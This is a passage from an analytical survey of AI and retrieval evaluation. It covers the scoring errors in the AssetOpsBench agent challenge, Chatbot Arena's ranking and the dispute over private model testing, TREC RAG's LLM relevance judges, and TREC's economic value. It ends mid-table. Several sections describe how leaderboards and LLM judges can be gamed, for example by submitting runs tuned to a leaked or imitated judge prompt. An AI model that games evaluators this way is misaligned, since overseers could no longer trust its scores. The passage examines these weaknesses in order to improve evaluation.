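An appendix gives the planning correlation as 0.62 (p = 0.04). These values fit a sample of 11, so the appendix probably covers only the fully ranked teams.

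Thirteen teams are too few to support Patel and colleagues' conclusion that public execution scores provide no information about hidden performance. With 13 teams, a correlation is statistically significant only if it is above about 0.55 or below about -0.55. The true correlation could be as high as 0.45, which would make the public score a modest but useful guide.

The number of scenarios limits what the results can show even more than the number of teams does. The official winner, Smart Maintenance Crew, led the public execution table with 72.73 and fell to 45.45 on the hidden set, a drop of three scenarios, while two other teams rose from 45.45 to 63.64, a gain of two. If an agent has a 55% chance of completing each of 11 independent scenarios, its score has a standard deviation of 15 points, and the difference between its scores on two such sets has a standard deviation of 21 points.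 With 110 scenarios, the standard deviation of a single score would be under 5 points.

When most teams are about equally good, noise on this scale can produce a correlation near zero even if the test measures the right thing. The hidden set also required little that was new. The full list in the paper's appendix shows that the hidden scenarios are mostly close variants of the development requests, often about the same chiller, although the main text places them in "unseen asset classes". For example, one development request is for all the events on a machine in June 2020, and its hidden counterpart is for those in the first week of June.

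The two sets were so similar that a consistent agent should have scored about the same on both. The disagreement is therefore more likely to come from random variation in the agents' runs or the LLM judge's marks than from a failure to cope with unfamiliar equipment. Running each submission several times on both sets would show how much of the disagreement was random.

The mean planning score fell by 11 points on the hidden set. The organisers chose each team's best public submission, which may explain part of the drop, because the best of several attempts is partly lucky, as with the best of several TREC runs. The hidden scenarios may also have been harder. The public planning scores separated teams poorly. Four teams tied at the top with 72.73, although the code that stands in for one of their entries was identical to the starter kit and another team's prompt was 12 times as long.

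### A term on the wrong scale

The official score for each track combined three parts:

track score = 0.6 × public score + 0.3 × hidden score + 0.1 × t-match

The t-match term measures semantic agreement and was meant to count for 10% of the total, but it runs from 0 to 1, while the public and hidden scores run from 0 to 100. Team WaterLevel's planning entry scored 43.64 + 16.36 + 0.05 = 60.05. On a scale of 0 to 100, its t-match of about 0.46 would have added 4.6 points instead of 0.05. Patel and colleagues found that the term never added more than 0.05 points to any track score.

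The final score gave planning a weight of 40% and execution 60%. Smart Maintenance Crew finished 0.227 points ahead of WaterLevel, a margin small enough for the scale error to matter:

| Scoring rule | First | Second | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | Smart Maintenance Crew | WaterLevel | 0.227 |
| Without t-match | Smart Maintenance Crew | WaterLevel | 0.230 |
| t-match rescaled to 0–100 | WaterLevel | Smart Maintenance Crew | 0.126 |
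| Equal weight for both tracks | WaterLevel | Smart Maintenance Crew | 0.398 |

The organisers then recalculated the ranking under 80 combinations of track weight and t-match scale. The official winner stayed first in only 44% of them, and the average Kendall's tau between the official ranking and the alternatives was 0.61. The sweep includes extreme settings, such as giving execution no weight, so the 44% is not the probability that the right team won. But both changes in the table are reasonable, and either one alone changes the winner.

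The hidden set was the only part of the test on which teams had received no feedback, yet it counted for half as much as the public one. Smart Maintenance Crew completed five of the 11 hidden scenarios in each track, while BlueCube, which finished fourth, completed six in planning and seven in execution. This shows how much the official result depended on the public scores, which teams had spent seven weeks trying to raise, though a gap of three scenarios out of 22 doesn't prove that BlueCube had the better agent.

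Organisers can catch scale errors before launch by running the formula on made-up scores and checking how much each term can change the total. They could also publish the ranking under several reasonable weights and declare a tie if the winner changes with the weights.

### How votes become a ranking

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Its operators renamed it LMArena and now call it Arena. A visitor types a request, reads responses from two anonymous models and votes for the better response or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

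Averaging each model's win rate would favour models that met weak opponents. The operators instead use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength π and assumes that

P(model i beats model j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

Software finds the chatbot strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, then converts them to a scale where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes, and a 17-point lead about 52%.

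Chatbot Arena can compare models from different months through shared opponents. Suppose model A beats B in 64 of 100 votes, and B beats C in 64 of 100. The odds are 1.78 to 1 in each case, so A's odds against C are 1.78 × 1.78 = 3.16 to 1, and A should win 76% of votes against C, even though the two were never paired. This is an advantage over a yearly campaign such as CLEF, where scores from two editions are based on different test collections.

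Ranking models from Arena votes works only if the votes come from comparable requests and enough comparisons link every model to the others. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of Arena requests in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. In the paper's simulation of four models and a gradual change of task, removing one model halfway through changed the order of the others.

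Rankings can also be inaccurate when models receive uneven numbers of votes. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes research comparing several ranking methods, which found that Bradley-Terry rankings were accurate only when each model had a similar number of comparisons. Otherwise, a new model could look stronger than it was.

Arena publishes a confidence interval for each score and shows the range of ranks that the intervals allow beside each rank. Suppose a model's interval runs from 1,490 to 1,510, one rival's interval starts at 1,515, and four other models' intervals overlap with the first model's. Arena would give the first model's range as second to sixth. TalentCLEF's organisers could mark ties in the same way.

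### Private tests before release

Singh and colleagues, several of them at the AI company Cohere, combined records of 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Cohere enters its own models on the leaderboard, an interest the researchers disclose. They found that some companies tested many unnamed versions of a model at once and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, or 43 including those on the separate image leaderboard. Google tested 10, and academic laboratories tested none.

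The size of the gain from publishing only the best score is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated that the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes and would shrink to zero as new votes arrived.

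A rough calculation supports the operators' view of the part of the gain that comes from luck alone. After 1,000 votes against equal opponents, a score has a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical versions would score about 22 points too high on average. After 3,000 votes, it would score about 13 points too high. Larger gains require voters to prefer some versions to others, and the operators consider finding the best version a legitimate use of the site.

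Even a small gain in score can move a model up several places when models are close together. As an experiment, Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The operators replied that the difference is noise because the confidence intervals overlap. They are right, but a company allowed to publish only the higher of two noisy scores still gains from the noise. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

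New votes also cannot correct for a version that a company has built to please voters. In April 2025, LMArena said that the Llama 4 Maverick model on its leaderboard was a version Meta had customised for human preference, and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Voters had therefore rated a different model from the one people could download, which LMArena promised in the same statement to add to the leaderboard.

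### Unequal access to votes and requests

Companies that run their own models receive every request that Arena sends them, and these requests are useful for training the next model. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's models had received 20.4% of all the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. On some days a single OpenAI or Google model appeared in up to 34% of the votes, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from the startup Reka.

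The operators replied that open models accounted for 40.9% of the votes, not the 8.8% they attributed to the paper. The figures differ mostly because the two sides defined "open" differently. Singh and colleagues' figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the 29.7% for models that release their weights but not everything else gives 38.6%, close to the operators' total.

To estimate how much the data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They tested each copy against Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena requests, with an LLM judge choosing the better answer.

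| Share of training data from Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly. The operators objected that no person had voted in this experiment. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's human rankings. But that correlation comes from comparing different models, so it does not show that a model trained on Arena data would gain as much with real voters. The experiment is better evidence that the model adapted to the kind of requests made on Arena than that it would rise by a particular amount in the rankings.

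Arena's requests repeat, which makes such adaptation easier. Of the Arena requests Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. Someone who has one month's questions therefore already has some of the next month's, even though Arena has no fixed test set to leak.

### Arena's rules in 2026

Since the dispute, the operators have changed many of their rules and listed the changes in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). In July 2025 they began to give more weight to votes on rarely shown models, which widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties. In September 2025 they began to label any model that a company had tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until it has enough new votes. They also filter out repeated requests, attempts to make a model reveal its name, and voters with unusual patterns.

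Singh and colleagues had made five recommendations. The table compares them with the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its current policy:

| Recommendation | Position in the current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Not adopted: the company gets the results privately |
| Limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time | Not adopted: several allowed, subject to capacity |
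| Remove open and proprietary models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Show models to voters fairly | Partly adopted: usually equal chances, with exceptions |
| List all removed models | Adopted |

The rules on released models are stricter. If a model is listed before its public release, the company must confirm in writing that the released version will be identical, and Arena removes the model if it differs. The company must also keep the model available for at least 30 days. These rules address the Maverick problem, but a company can still test 27 versions and publish one. The label warns readers of this advantage but doesn't give the number of versions tested.

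Arena has become a business. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports annualised revenue of $100 million from paid evaluations. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Arena says its site has collected more than 82 million votes. Its customers probably include companies whose models it ranks publicly. This is not evidence of favouritism, but it makes outside checks more important.

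Outsiders can make some of those checks. LMArena released its ranking code with example data, so anyone can recompute a ranking from the published votes. But it publishes only a fraction of its votes, and outsiders cannot recalculate the scores of private model versions.

Rankings on Agent Arena, a newer leaderboard, also depend on the scoring formula, as they do on AssetOpsBench. Since June 2026 it has ranked models by signals from real work sessions, such as how often users object to what an agent does. One signal measured how quickly an agent recovered after a failed command, so an agent that never failed got no credit. In October 2026 the operators replaced it with the number of failures per command, and many models changed rank. They explained the change publicly and promised to recalculate the old scores, which lets readers tell whether a score changed because of the formula or the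 model.

### Which safeguards carry over

The AssetOpsBench challenge had most of the protections of a TREC track or CLEF lab, and Arena has only some of them:

| Safeguard | TREC or CLEF campaign | AssetOpsBench challenge | Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limit on attempts | A few official runs | 50 per team | No fixed number |
| Test without earlier feedback | Yes | 11 scenarios, 30% of the score | New requests, some repeated |
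| Scores of all entries kept public | Runs archived at TREC | Scoring records released | Only released models |
| Account of how each system works | System papers | Code for many entries | Not required |

A limit on attempts is easy to apply to claims about chatbots and agents. A company could test several versions privately, name one as its entry before seeing the votes, and report how many it had tried. Arena could enforce this and still allow surprise releases by publishing the private scores once the final model is out.

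It is even more important for models than for search campaigns that the tested system be the released one, because a chatbot behind a website can change any day, while a TREC run is a fixed output file. Each chatbot score should therefore be reported with the exact version and the dates of the votes. For an agent, the record should also include the surrounding code, since the planning and execution tracks compared only that code.

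A single deadline is harder to carry over from campaigns to chatbot leaderboards, because companies release models throughout the year and a yearly table would soon be out of date. The deadline keeps the test blind, and an open leaderboard can partly replace it by counting only votes cast after a model's release. Extra votes reduce how much a score depends on chance, but they do not remove an advantage gained by training on Arena's own requests. To address that advantage, a company's claim needs support from a test whose requests the company has never received.

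Of CLEF's safeguards, system papers are the hardest to apply to leaderboards. Companies rarely disclose a leading model's training data or methods in the detail that CLEF expects of its teams, so a first place on Arena shows that voters preferred a product but gives other researchers little information about how to build one. The AssetOpsBench organizers could examine the causes of results only because they collected code and had every team use the same base model, which meant they could not compare models.

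Arena also lacks the answer key that a campaign has. TREC assessors judge documents against a stated need, while an Arena voter may prefer an answer for its accuracy, tone or length. Arena's operators offer a ranking that adjusts for style, which helps with tone and length. But people often ask chatbots about things they don't know, and their votes then can't show whether an answer is correct. An Arena rank is therefore evidence of what users like, and a buyer who needs correct answers would also need to test accuracy on questions with known answers.

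## TREC's retrieval-augmented generation track: language models as judges

Unlike Arena, TREC's retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) track has an answer key, but language models now produce much of it. RAG systems, which find passages and write an answer from them, also use language models, so a system may score high partly because it makes the same choices as the language model judging it.

### Three editions of the track

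The TREC RAG Track began in 2024 with three tasks, according to its website. In the retrieval task, systems return a ranked list of passages. In the augmented generation task, every team receives the same passages and writes answers from them. In the full task, each team does both steps with its own software. The 2024 retrieval task received 77 runs from 19 teams.

In 2025 the organisers added a fourth task, in which teams submit relevance judgments instead of search results. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, give these counts:

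| Task in 2025 | Groups | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 12 | 46 |
| Augmented generation | 9 | 25 |
| Full task | 16 | 51 |
| Relevance judgments | 5 | 36 |

The 12 groups in the retrieval task include the organisers, who contributed eight of the 46 runs as baselines. Software generated the 105 queries, each a few sentences long, from clusters of related questions. Answers could be up to 400 words.

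*DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Yale University that took part, describes the 2026 rules. Teams had 119 queries, a collection of about 553 million documents and up to 1,024 words per answer. The organisers had dropped the augmented generation task, so every system had to find its own evidence.

### How far people agree

An LLM judge can disagree with a human assessor without being a bad judge, because human assessors also disagree with each other. NIST's rule of thumb is that a human searcher could expect about 65% precision at 65% recall. For example, if two assessors each mark 100 documents as relevant and 65 are on both lists, they have marked 135 different documents, so their overlap is 65/135, or 48%.

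In 1998 Voorhees tested whether disagreement between assessors changes the results of a TREC campaign. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) summarises her finding that the relative order of the systems stayed the same even though people's judgments differed. One likely reason is that a strict assessor lowers every system's score, and a few odd decisions have little effect on an average over many topics.

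In 2001 Soboroff and two colleagues marked random documents from TREC's pools as relevant. When systems were scored against these random judgments, the best systems looked like the worst. Other researchers later explained that the random judgments favored runs that returned the same documents as many other runs, and that the best runs did badly because they found documents the others missed.

Errors in an answer key therefore do little harm if they are unrelated to the systems being ranked, but they distort the ranking if they favour one kind of system. The dispute over LLM judges is largely about which kind of error the judges make.

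### How UMBRELA grades a passage

The track's main judging tool in 2024 was UMBRELA. Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024), in *UMBRELA*, wrote this free software to reproduce a method from Microsoft's Bing, which has used language models alongside expert staff to label search results since late 2022. UMBRELA sends one query and one passage at a time to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and asks for a grade:

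| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The passage has nothing to do with the query |
| 1 | It seems related but contains no part of an answer |
| 2 | It answers at least part of the query, but unclearly or among other material |
| 3 | It is devoted to the query and answers at least part of it |

The prompt tells the model to consider what the searcher probably wanted, how well the passage matches that need, and how far to trust the passage. The model then gives a final grade without reasons. The prompt contains no examples of graded passages.

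Researchers check a language model judge by comparing its labels with those of human assessors, and by comparing the rankings of runs that the two sets of labels produce. They often measure agreement between labels with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. If the model and an assessor each accept half the passages and agree on 75% of all passages, they would be expected to agree on 50% by chance, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5.

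*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports that UMBRELA's kappa with human judges was between 0.42 and 0.50 on the five Deep Learning collections from 2019 to 2023. Agreement was much higher on the ranking of submitted runs, with a Kendall's tau of 0.85 to 0.95 when runs were scored by MAP. Voorhees found a similar pattern among human assessors. But the judgments for these collections were already public, so some of them might have been in the model's training data.

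### Human, machine and mixed judging in 2024

The 2024 track was a better test because the organisers used new queries, taking 301 from Bing's logs shortly before the deadline. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) compared four procedures for judging relevance on pools of each run's top 20 passages.

In the first procedure, NIST's assessors judged everything. In the second, they judged only passages that UMBRELA had graded 1 or higher, without seeing the grades. In the third, they saw the grades and could change them. In the fourth, UMBRELA judged all 301 queries alone. The table compares the ranking of the 77 runs based on UMBRELA's judgments with the ranking from each of the other three procedures, on the same queries.

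| Procedure | Queries | Passages judged by people, per query | Tau, NDCG at 20 | Tau, NDCG at 100 | Average tau on single queries, NDCG at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 27 | 332 | 0.890 | 0.944 | 0.553 |
| People after filtering | 29 | 188 | 0.885 | 0.922 | 0.616 |
| People correcting grades | 30 | 195 | 0.867 | 0.943 | 0.718 |

A tau of 0.89 means that about 160 of the 2,926 pairs of runs changed order. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA could replace human judges for ranking runs in campaigns like TREC, and that combining human and machine judging brought no obvious benefit to justify its cost.

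Their evidence for the second conclusion is weaker. Each query went through only one of the procedures involving people, so the researchers could compare mixed and purely human judging only across different queries. Agreement on individual queries was higher when assessors saw the grades, but this may be because the grades influenced them.

UMBRELA graded passages more generously than the assessors did. On the 27 queries that people judged without its help, it gave grade 2 or 3 to about 110 passages per query, while the assessors gave those grades to 84. For a query about what the Roman general Marius had changed, UMBRELA gave the top grade to a passage that described him without naming him, and the assessor rejected it. In another case the assessor seems to have been wrong, accepting a passage on Eastern European heritage for a question about cancer on the "east coast".

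Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that they had no second human assessor for the same queries. Without one, nobody can tell whether two people would reach a figure higher than 0.89.

### What the critics object to

The strongest argument for LLM judges is their lower cost. Soboroff estimates that judging one TREC track usually takes six contractors two to four weeks. UMBRELA graded an average of 360 passages for each of the 301 queries, about 108,000 in all, more than NIST's assessors judged for TREC-8.

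Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reanalysed the same data and found that agreement was much weaker among the best runs. They then reordered all the runs by UMBRELA's grades and scored them again, to simulate what would happen if every team used UMBRELA as the last step of its system.

| Runs compared | Tau between UMBRELA and people | Tau after every run is reordered by UMBRELA |
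|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Part of the drop in the middle column would occur with any judge. The best runs have similar scores, and people had judged only 27 queries, so the human ranking is uncertain at the top. The figures show that UMBRELA's ranking cannot establish which of the top runs is best, but they do not prove that it ranked those runs wrongly.

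In the simulation, twelve systems had NDCG scores above 0.95 with UMBRELA's judgments but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human judgments. This is the worst case, because entrants would not have the organisers' exact grades.

Clarke's team also submitted a run designed to exploit the judge. The team pooled the top 20 passages from 15 preliminary runs and had GPT-4o grade them and then compare the best ones in pairs. The run came fifth under UMBRELA and 28th under human judgment. For a second run, the team reordered the track's baseline with another grading prompt, which raised it from seventh to third under UMBRELA and from ninth to fourth under human judgment. Teams therefore have an honest reason to build a judge like UMBRELA into their systems, which can make the evaluation circular even when no one is trying to cheat.

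Researchers saw this risk early. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), which Clarke and Dietz wrote with others, considers whether a judge might be too expensive to use as a search system. The expense would protect the evaluation unless teams used the judge only to reorder a few documents, as Clarke's team later did.

Soboroff's objection would hold even if no team copied the judge. Deciding whether a document is relevant is the same task as retrieving it, so scoring a run against an LLM's judgments measures how closely the run matches that LLM. Suppose people consider passages A and C relevant to a query, while the judge accepts A and B:

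| System's ranking | Average precision, judge's key | Average precision, human key |
|---|---|---|
| Same choices as the judge (A, B, C) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Same choices as people (A, C, B) | 0.83 | 1.00 |

The system that serves people better scores lower. A newer model would face the same problem, because its corrections of the old judge would be scored as mistakes against the key.

Soboroff accepts that human judgments also set a ceiling, but search engines exist to serve people, so human performance is a reasonable ideal. Soboroff would also allow an LLM judge that has information the systems lack, such as training on human judgments for the same queries. The ceiling argument shows that no system can outscore its judge, which matters most for the leading systems. It doesn't show that the judge ranks weaker systems badly.

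### A judge that preferred rankers to a perfect ranking

In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) tested directly for shared errors. They had several language models reorder BM25's top 100 passages on the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning collections. They also built artificial rankings from the human labels, one in perfect order and others with deliberate errors, such as swapping the best passage with the worst. The table gives NDCG over the top ten for 2019. The perfect order scores below 1 because it could use only passages that BM25 had found.

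| Ranking | Human judgments | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| RankT5, a language-model ranker | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash as ranker | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Perfect order | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| Perfect order, best and worst swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 |

In both 2019 and 2020, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro placed all seven language-model rankings above the perfect ranking. Some of those rankers used older models from outside the Gemini family, so the preference was not limited to its own family. On the artificial rankings alone, its order matched the human order fairly well in 2020 (tau 0.867) but less well in 2019 (0.600).

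The perfect order has an advantage under human judgment because it was built from the same labels used to score it. A second assessor would also have scored it below 0.892. The experiment therefore probably exaggerates the bias, but it seems unlikely that another person would have scored all seven rankers above the perfect order.

Balog and colleagues found no sign that the judge grades machine-written text higher. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the passages in 4,000 query-passage pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the rewritten versions slightly more low grades than the originals. The bias in this experiment came from the rankers' choice of passages. The researchers recommend using LLM judges to make better use of assessors' limited time rather than to replace them.

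### Newer evidence from 2025 and 2026

The 2025 track replaced the single judge with five models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. People judged 22 of the 105 queries. Upadhyay and colleagues describe the automatic scores as a reliable substitute for human judgments when ranking whole runs. The two retrieval tables for those 22 queries partly support this, with the same ten runs at the top of both and the same two in first and second place.

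Among the top ten runs, 11 of the 45 pairs changed order, giving a tau of 0.51. Six of these changes involve the runs that people ranked sixth to ninth, whose human scores lie within 0.003 of one another, so a change in their order means little. Using several models seems to work well for finding the leading runs but not for ranking them.

In 2025, language models also split each query into subtopics, which people then reviewed. To score written answers, the models drafted nuggets, the short facts that a good answer should contain, and checked which nuggets each answer included. On one main score, automatic and human results agreed least when models did every step, and most when NIST's assessors had edited the nuggets and a model only matched them to answers. This is better evidence for mixed judging than the 2024 comparison, because it uses the same queries throughout.

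Agreement also depends on the task and the measure. In a TREC test of systems that help readers judge the news, *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) reports a tau of 0.678 over 33 runs, so about 85 of the 528 pairs of runs changed order. *NormasTCU* (2026), on a collection in Brazilian Portuguese, found LLM judgments too generous but adequate for comparing systems on NDCG or reciprocal rank, though not on precision or recall over the top ten.

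Meng and colleagues accepted Soboroff's premise that judging and ranking are the same task, and used eight existing rankers as judges. Some of these judges matched or outperformed UMBRELA in 40% to 50% of comparisons with human assessors. But each judge ranked its own results first and those of its own model family next. A judge that accepts every passage above a certain score will almost inevitably favour a system that sorts by that same score. The preference for related models is more informative because it suggests that models can share errors without being identical.

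In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted one answer-writing system to an LLM judge. The system earned near-perfect scores when the judge's prompt or list of nuggets had leaked or could be predicted. Keeping the prompt secret is therefore only a partial defence.

Imitating the judge can also fail, as it did in the Yale team's 2026 entry. The official scoring counted a document as relevant if UMBRELA graded it 2 or higher. The team ran the UMBRELA prompt on two smaller models and submitted a document if either model graded it 2 or higher. Only 45.5% of the submitted documents were relevant under the official judgments.

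The gap was even larger for the team's written answers, in which human assessors found 46% of the essential facts and the automatic method found 8%. Such a gap would not affect the ranking if it were the same for every team, but one team's scores are not enough to establish that.

TREC now has a track, Auto-Judge, for testing language models as judges. According to its abstract, each TREC track picks its own preferred judge, with little evidence that the choice is the best one. Participants receive anonymised runs from other tracks and submit a predicted leaderboard. The organisers planned to compare the 2026 predictions with human assessments after that year's conference.

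### What cheaper judging changes for teams

Using language models as judges lets organisers use more queries. With 301 queries instead of 27, the standard error of a run's average score falls to about 30% of its former size, if scores vary equally across queries in both sets. A reader could then distinguish runs whose scores are too close to separate with 27. But extra queries do not reduce a judge's bias, so if the judge favours one kind of system, a larger test makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

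With language models as judges, pools can also be deeper and include more runs. In 2025 NIST's assessors had time to judge only documents from each group's three highest-priority retrieval runs, while a language model could have covered every run. It could also grade new passages from a system built after the campaign, which would otherwise count as irrelevant. Varied runs would still matter, because a judge can grade only the passages that some system finds.

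The results then depend on the choice of model. In the Yale team's development data, where all the judges used versions of the same grading method, Ministral-3-14B gave 75.9% of the pooled documents a grade of 2 or higher, while GPT-5.5 gave 49.4% such a grade. Organisers therefore need to publish the exact model and prompt, at least after the deadline, and store every label. NIST already labels its human judgments by procedure on its *2024 RAG Search Track* page, so others can analyse each procedure separately.

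Organisers could also use a machine to rank all the runs and people to judge the documents that separate the leading runs. This would put human effort where the machine was least reliable in the 2024 and 2025 comparisons.

### The LLM judge in TalentCLEF's skill task

TalentCLEF's 2026 skill task had some of the same risk, because its judgments came partly from an LLM judge. In the overview by Gasco and colleagues, the top four of the nine ranked teams are also the only four reported to have used LLMs:

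| Team | Graded NDCG | Reported use of LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| classum | 0.8068 | Generating extra data |
| NightSun | 0.7913 | Expanding queries and reranking |
| bipboopbipboop | 0.7793 | Expanding queries and reranking |
| hr_gradient | 0.7399 | Generating extra data |
| Five other teams | 0.6458 to 0.7088 | None reported |

This pattern would appear if LLMs helped teams find the right skills, but also if the judge and the entrants made similar mistakes. The résumé task gives some reason to favour the first explanation, because human experts made its judgments and its top four teams also used language models. But the two tasks differ a lot, and a résumé contains much more text for a model to interpret than a job title does.

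Human checks should also have removed some of the judge's errors, but it is unclear how many labels people reviewed. The semantic techniques that the organisers used alongside the judge could also introduce bias. If these techniques proposed skills whose embeddings are close to that of a job title, teams using embedding models would have an advantage even without an LLM judge.

The organisers could test this without new annotation, because annotators judged a smaller set of skills for the same job titles in 2025. The organisers could remove all other skills from each 2026 ranking and score what remains against the 2025 judgments. If the four teams kept their lead, errors shared with the LLM judge would be an unlikely explanation. The organisers revised the skill set when they enlarged it, so they would first have to match the old skills to the new ones.

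## TREC and CLEF over the decades: what the campaigns have achieved

Errors in an answer key can spoil one year's ranking, but researchers use a campaign's data, software and papers for years afterwards. The value of TREC and CLEF therefore depends on more than their results tables. The most ambitious attempt to measure this value estimated TREC's worth in money.

### What TREC was worth to researchers

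In 2008 NIST hired RTI International, a research institute, to estimate TREC's costs and benefits between 1991 and 2009. *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) concluded that every dollar NIST and its partners spent had brought researchers $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits.

Nobody buys TREC's resources at a market price, so the researchers asked the people who used them. They first considered asking how much time and money TREC had saved, but many users couldn't say, because without TREC they would have done different research. They turned instead to contingent valuation, a method that environmental economists use to price things like clean air. An online survey showed each respondent an amount and asked whether TREC had contributed at least that much to their organisation's research. A "yes" led to a higher amount and a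 "no" to a lower one. The amounts came from a formula:

amount = years of use × (membership fee + researchers × $146,326 × percentage)

The fee was roughly what an organisation would pay each year to join a supplier of language data, $200,000 for a company and $20,000 for a university. One researcher cost $146,326 a year, and the percentage started at 50%. A company with five search researchers and ten years of use would first see a figure of about $5.7 million, then $7.1 million if it answered "yes" or $3.8 million if it answered "no". A university group with the same size and years of use would start at $3.9 million.

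Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that the starting amount can affect the answers in such a game. This matters because companies, which saw the higher amounts, account for $90.2 million of the $105.1 million in reported benefits, although only 28 of the 93 American respondents worked for companies. The companies' reported benefits also jump from $3.3 million in 1997 to $8.6 million in 1998, so a few large answers probably dominate the total.

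The sample was also biased towards TREC. RTI advertised the survey on TREC's own mailing list and on one for information retrieval researchers, and 83% of the American respondents had attended a TREC workshop. Companies usually estimated what it would have cost to reach the same quality without TREC, while academics usually estimated how much work they would have wasted without it.

The costs, about $30 million, include conference fees and travel but not the time teams spent on their entries. Rowe and colleagues left out this time because some respondents may already have deducted it, and because the teams would have been doing research anyway. But the dollar benefits also exclude benefits to people who only use search engines. The lower ratio includes only the benefits that respondents reported, and the higher adds an estimate for organisations that did not answer.

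Every figure also assumes that without TREC nobody would ever have started a similar programme, although Rowe and colleagues accept that another agency might eventually have done so. If an equivalent programme had begun in 2000, only the benefits up to 1999 would be attributable to TREC. On the study's yearly figures, the net gain from reported benefits would then fall from $75 million to about $24 million, but the ratio of benefits to costs would still be about three. If respondents had also overstated TREC's value threefold, that ratio would be just above one. The survey is therefore fairly good evidence that TREC repaid its cost, but the exact return is very uncertain.

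### The share of web search credited to TREC

Rowe and colleagues also asked researchers how much web search would have improved between 1999 and 2009 if computers and the web had stayed the same. On average, respondents thought people could find what they needed 215% faster, and they credited TREC with 32% of the improvement. Rowe and colleagues calculated that without TREC's share, Americans would have spent up to 3.15 billion more hours on search engines over the period.

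These figures are averages of guesses. Respondents chose from ranges that ran up to "1000+%", so a few very high guesses could pull the average up. Taken literally, 215% faster means less than a third of the time, but Rowe and colleagues describe it as about half. They left the estimate out of their calculation of dollar benefits and pointed out that people with worse search engines would probably have searched less.

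Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, gave RTI a reason to doubt the 32%. He praised TREC for reviving research on information retrieval, but thought its influence on web search had weakened from the early 2000s, when its document sets fell behind those of the search companies. The survey question covers mostly those years. Varian also gave the clearest example of direct influence, from the mid-1990s. He said the search engine Inktomi was based on a ranking formula that William Cooper, a Berkeley researcher, had published at TREC. This example shows how TREC's results could reach the public, but a single case is not enough to support a percentage.

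### Ten years of CLEF scores

In *3.5K runs, 5K topics, 3M assessments and 70M measures*, Ferro and Silvello (2017) looked for progress in CLEF scores over ten years of tasks in which systems searched documents in one language, in a language other than the query's, or in several languages at once. They could not repeat the SMART experiment from TREC, in which one group ran all the old versions of its system on every collection. In *CLEF 2000*, an earlier summary of the work, Ferro and Silvello (2015) explain that many systems rely on online dictionaries and translation services, which change over time, so the same program would not give the same results later.

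They instead used score standardisation, Webber, Moffat and Zobel's method of scoring each run by its distance from the mean of a reference group, here all the runs in that year's task. Ferro's slides on the research, *Multilingual Information Access* (2016), show the last step, which uses the normal distribution to convert this distance into a number between 0 and 1, so that a run exactly at the mean gets 0.5.

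Measuring runs against each other removes any improvement that all the teams share. Suppose three runs answer a query one year, and the next year every run does better by 0.20:

| | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision, first year | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
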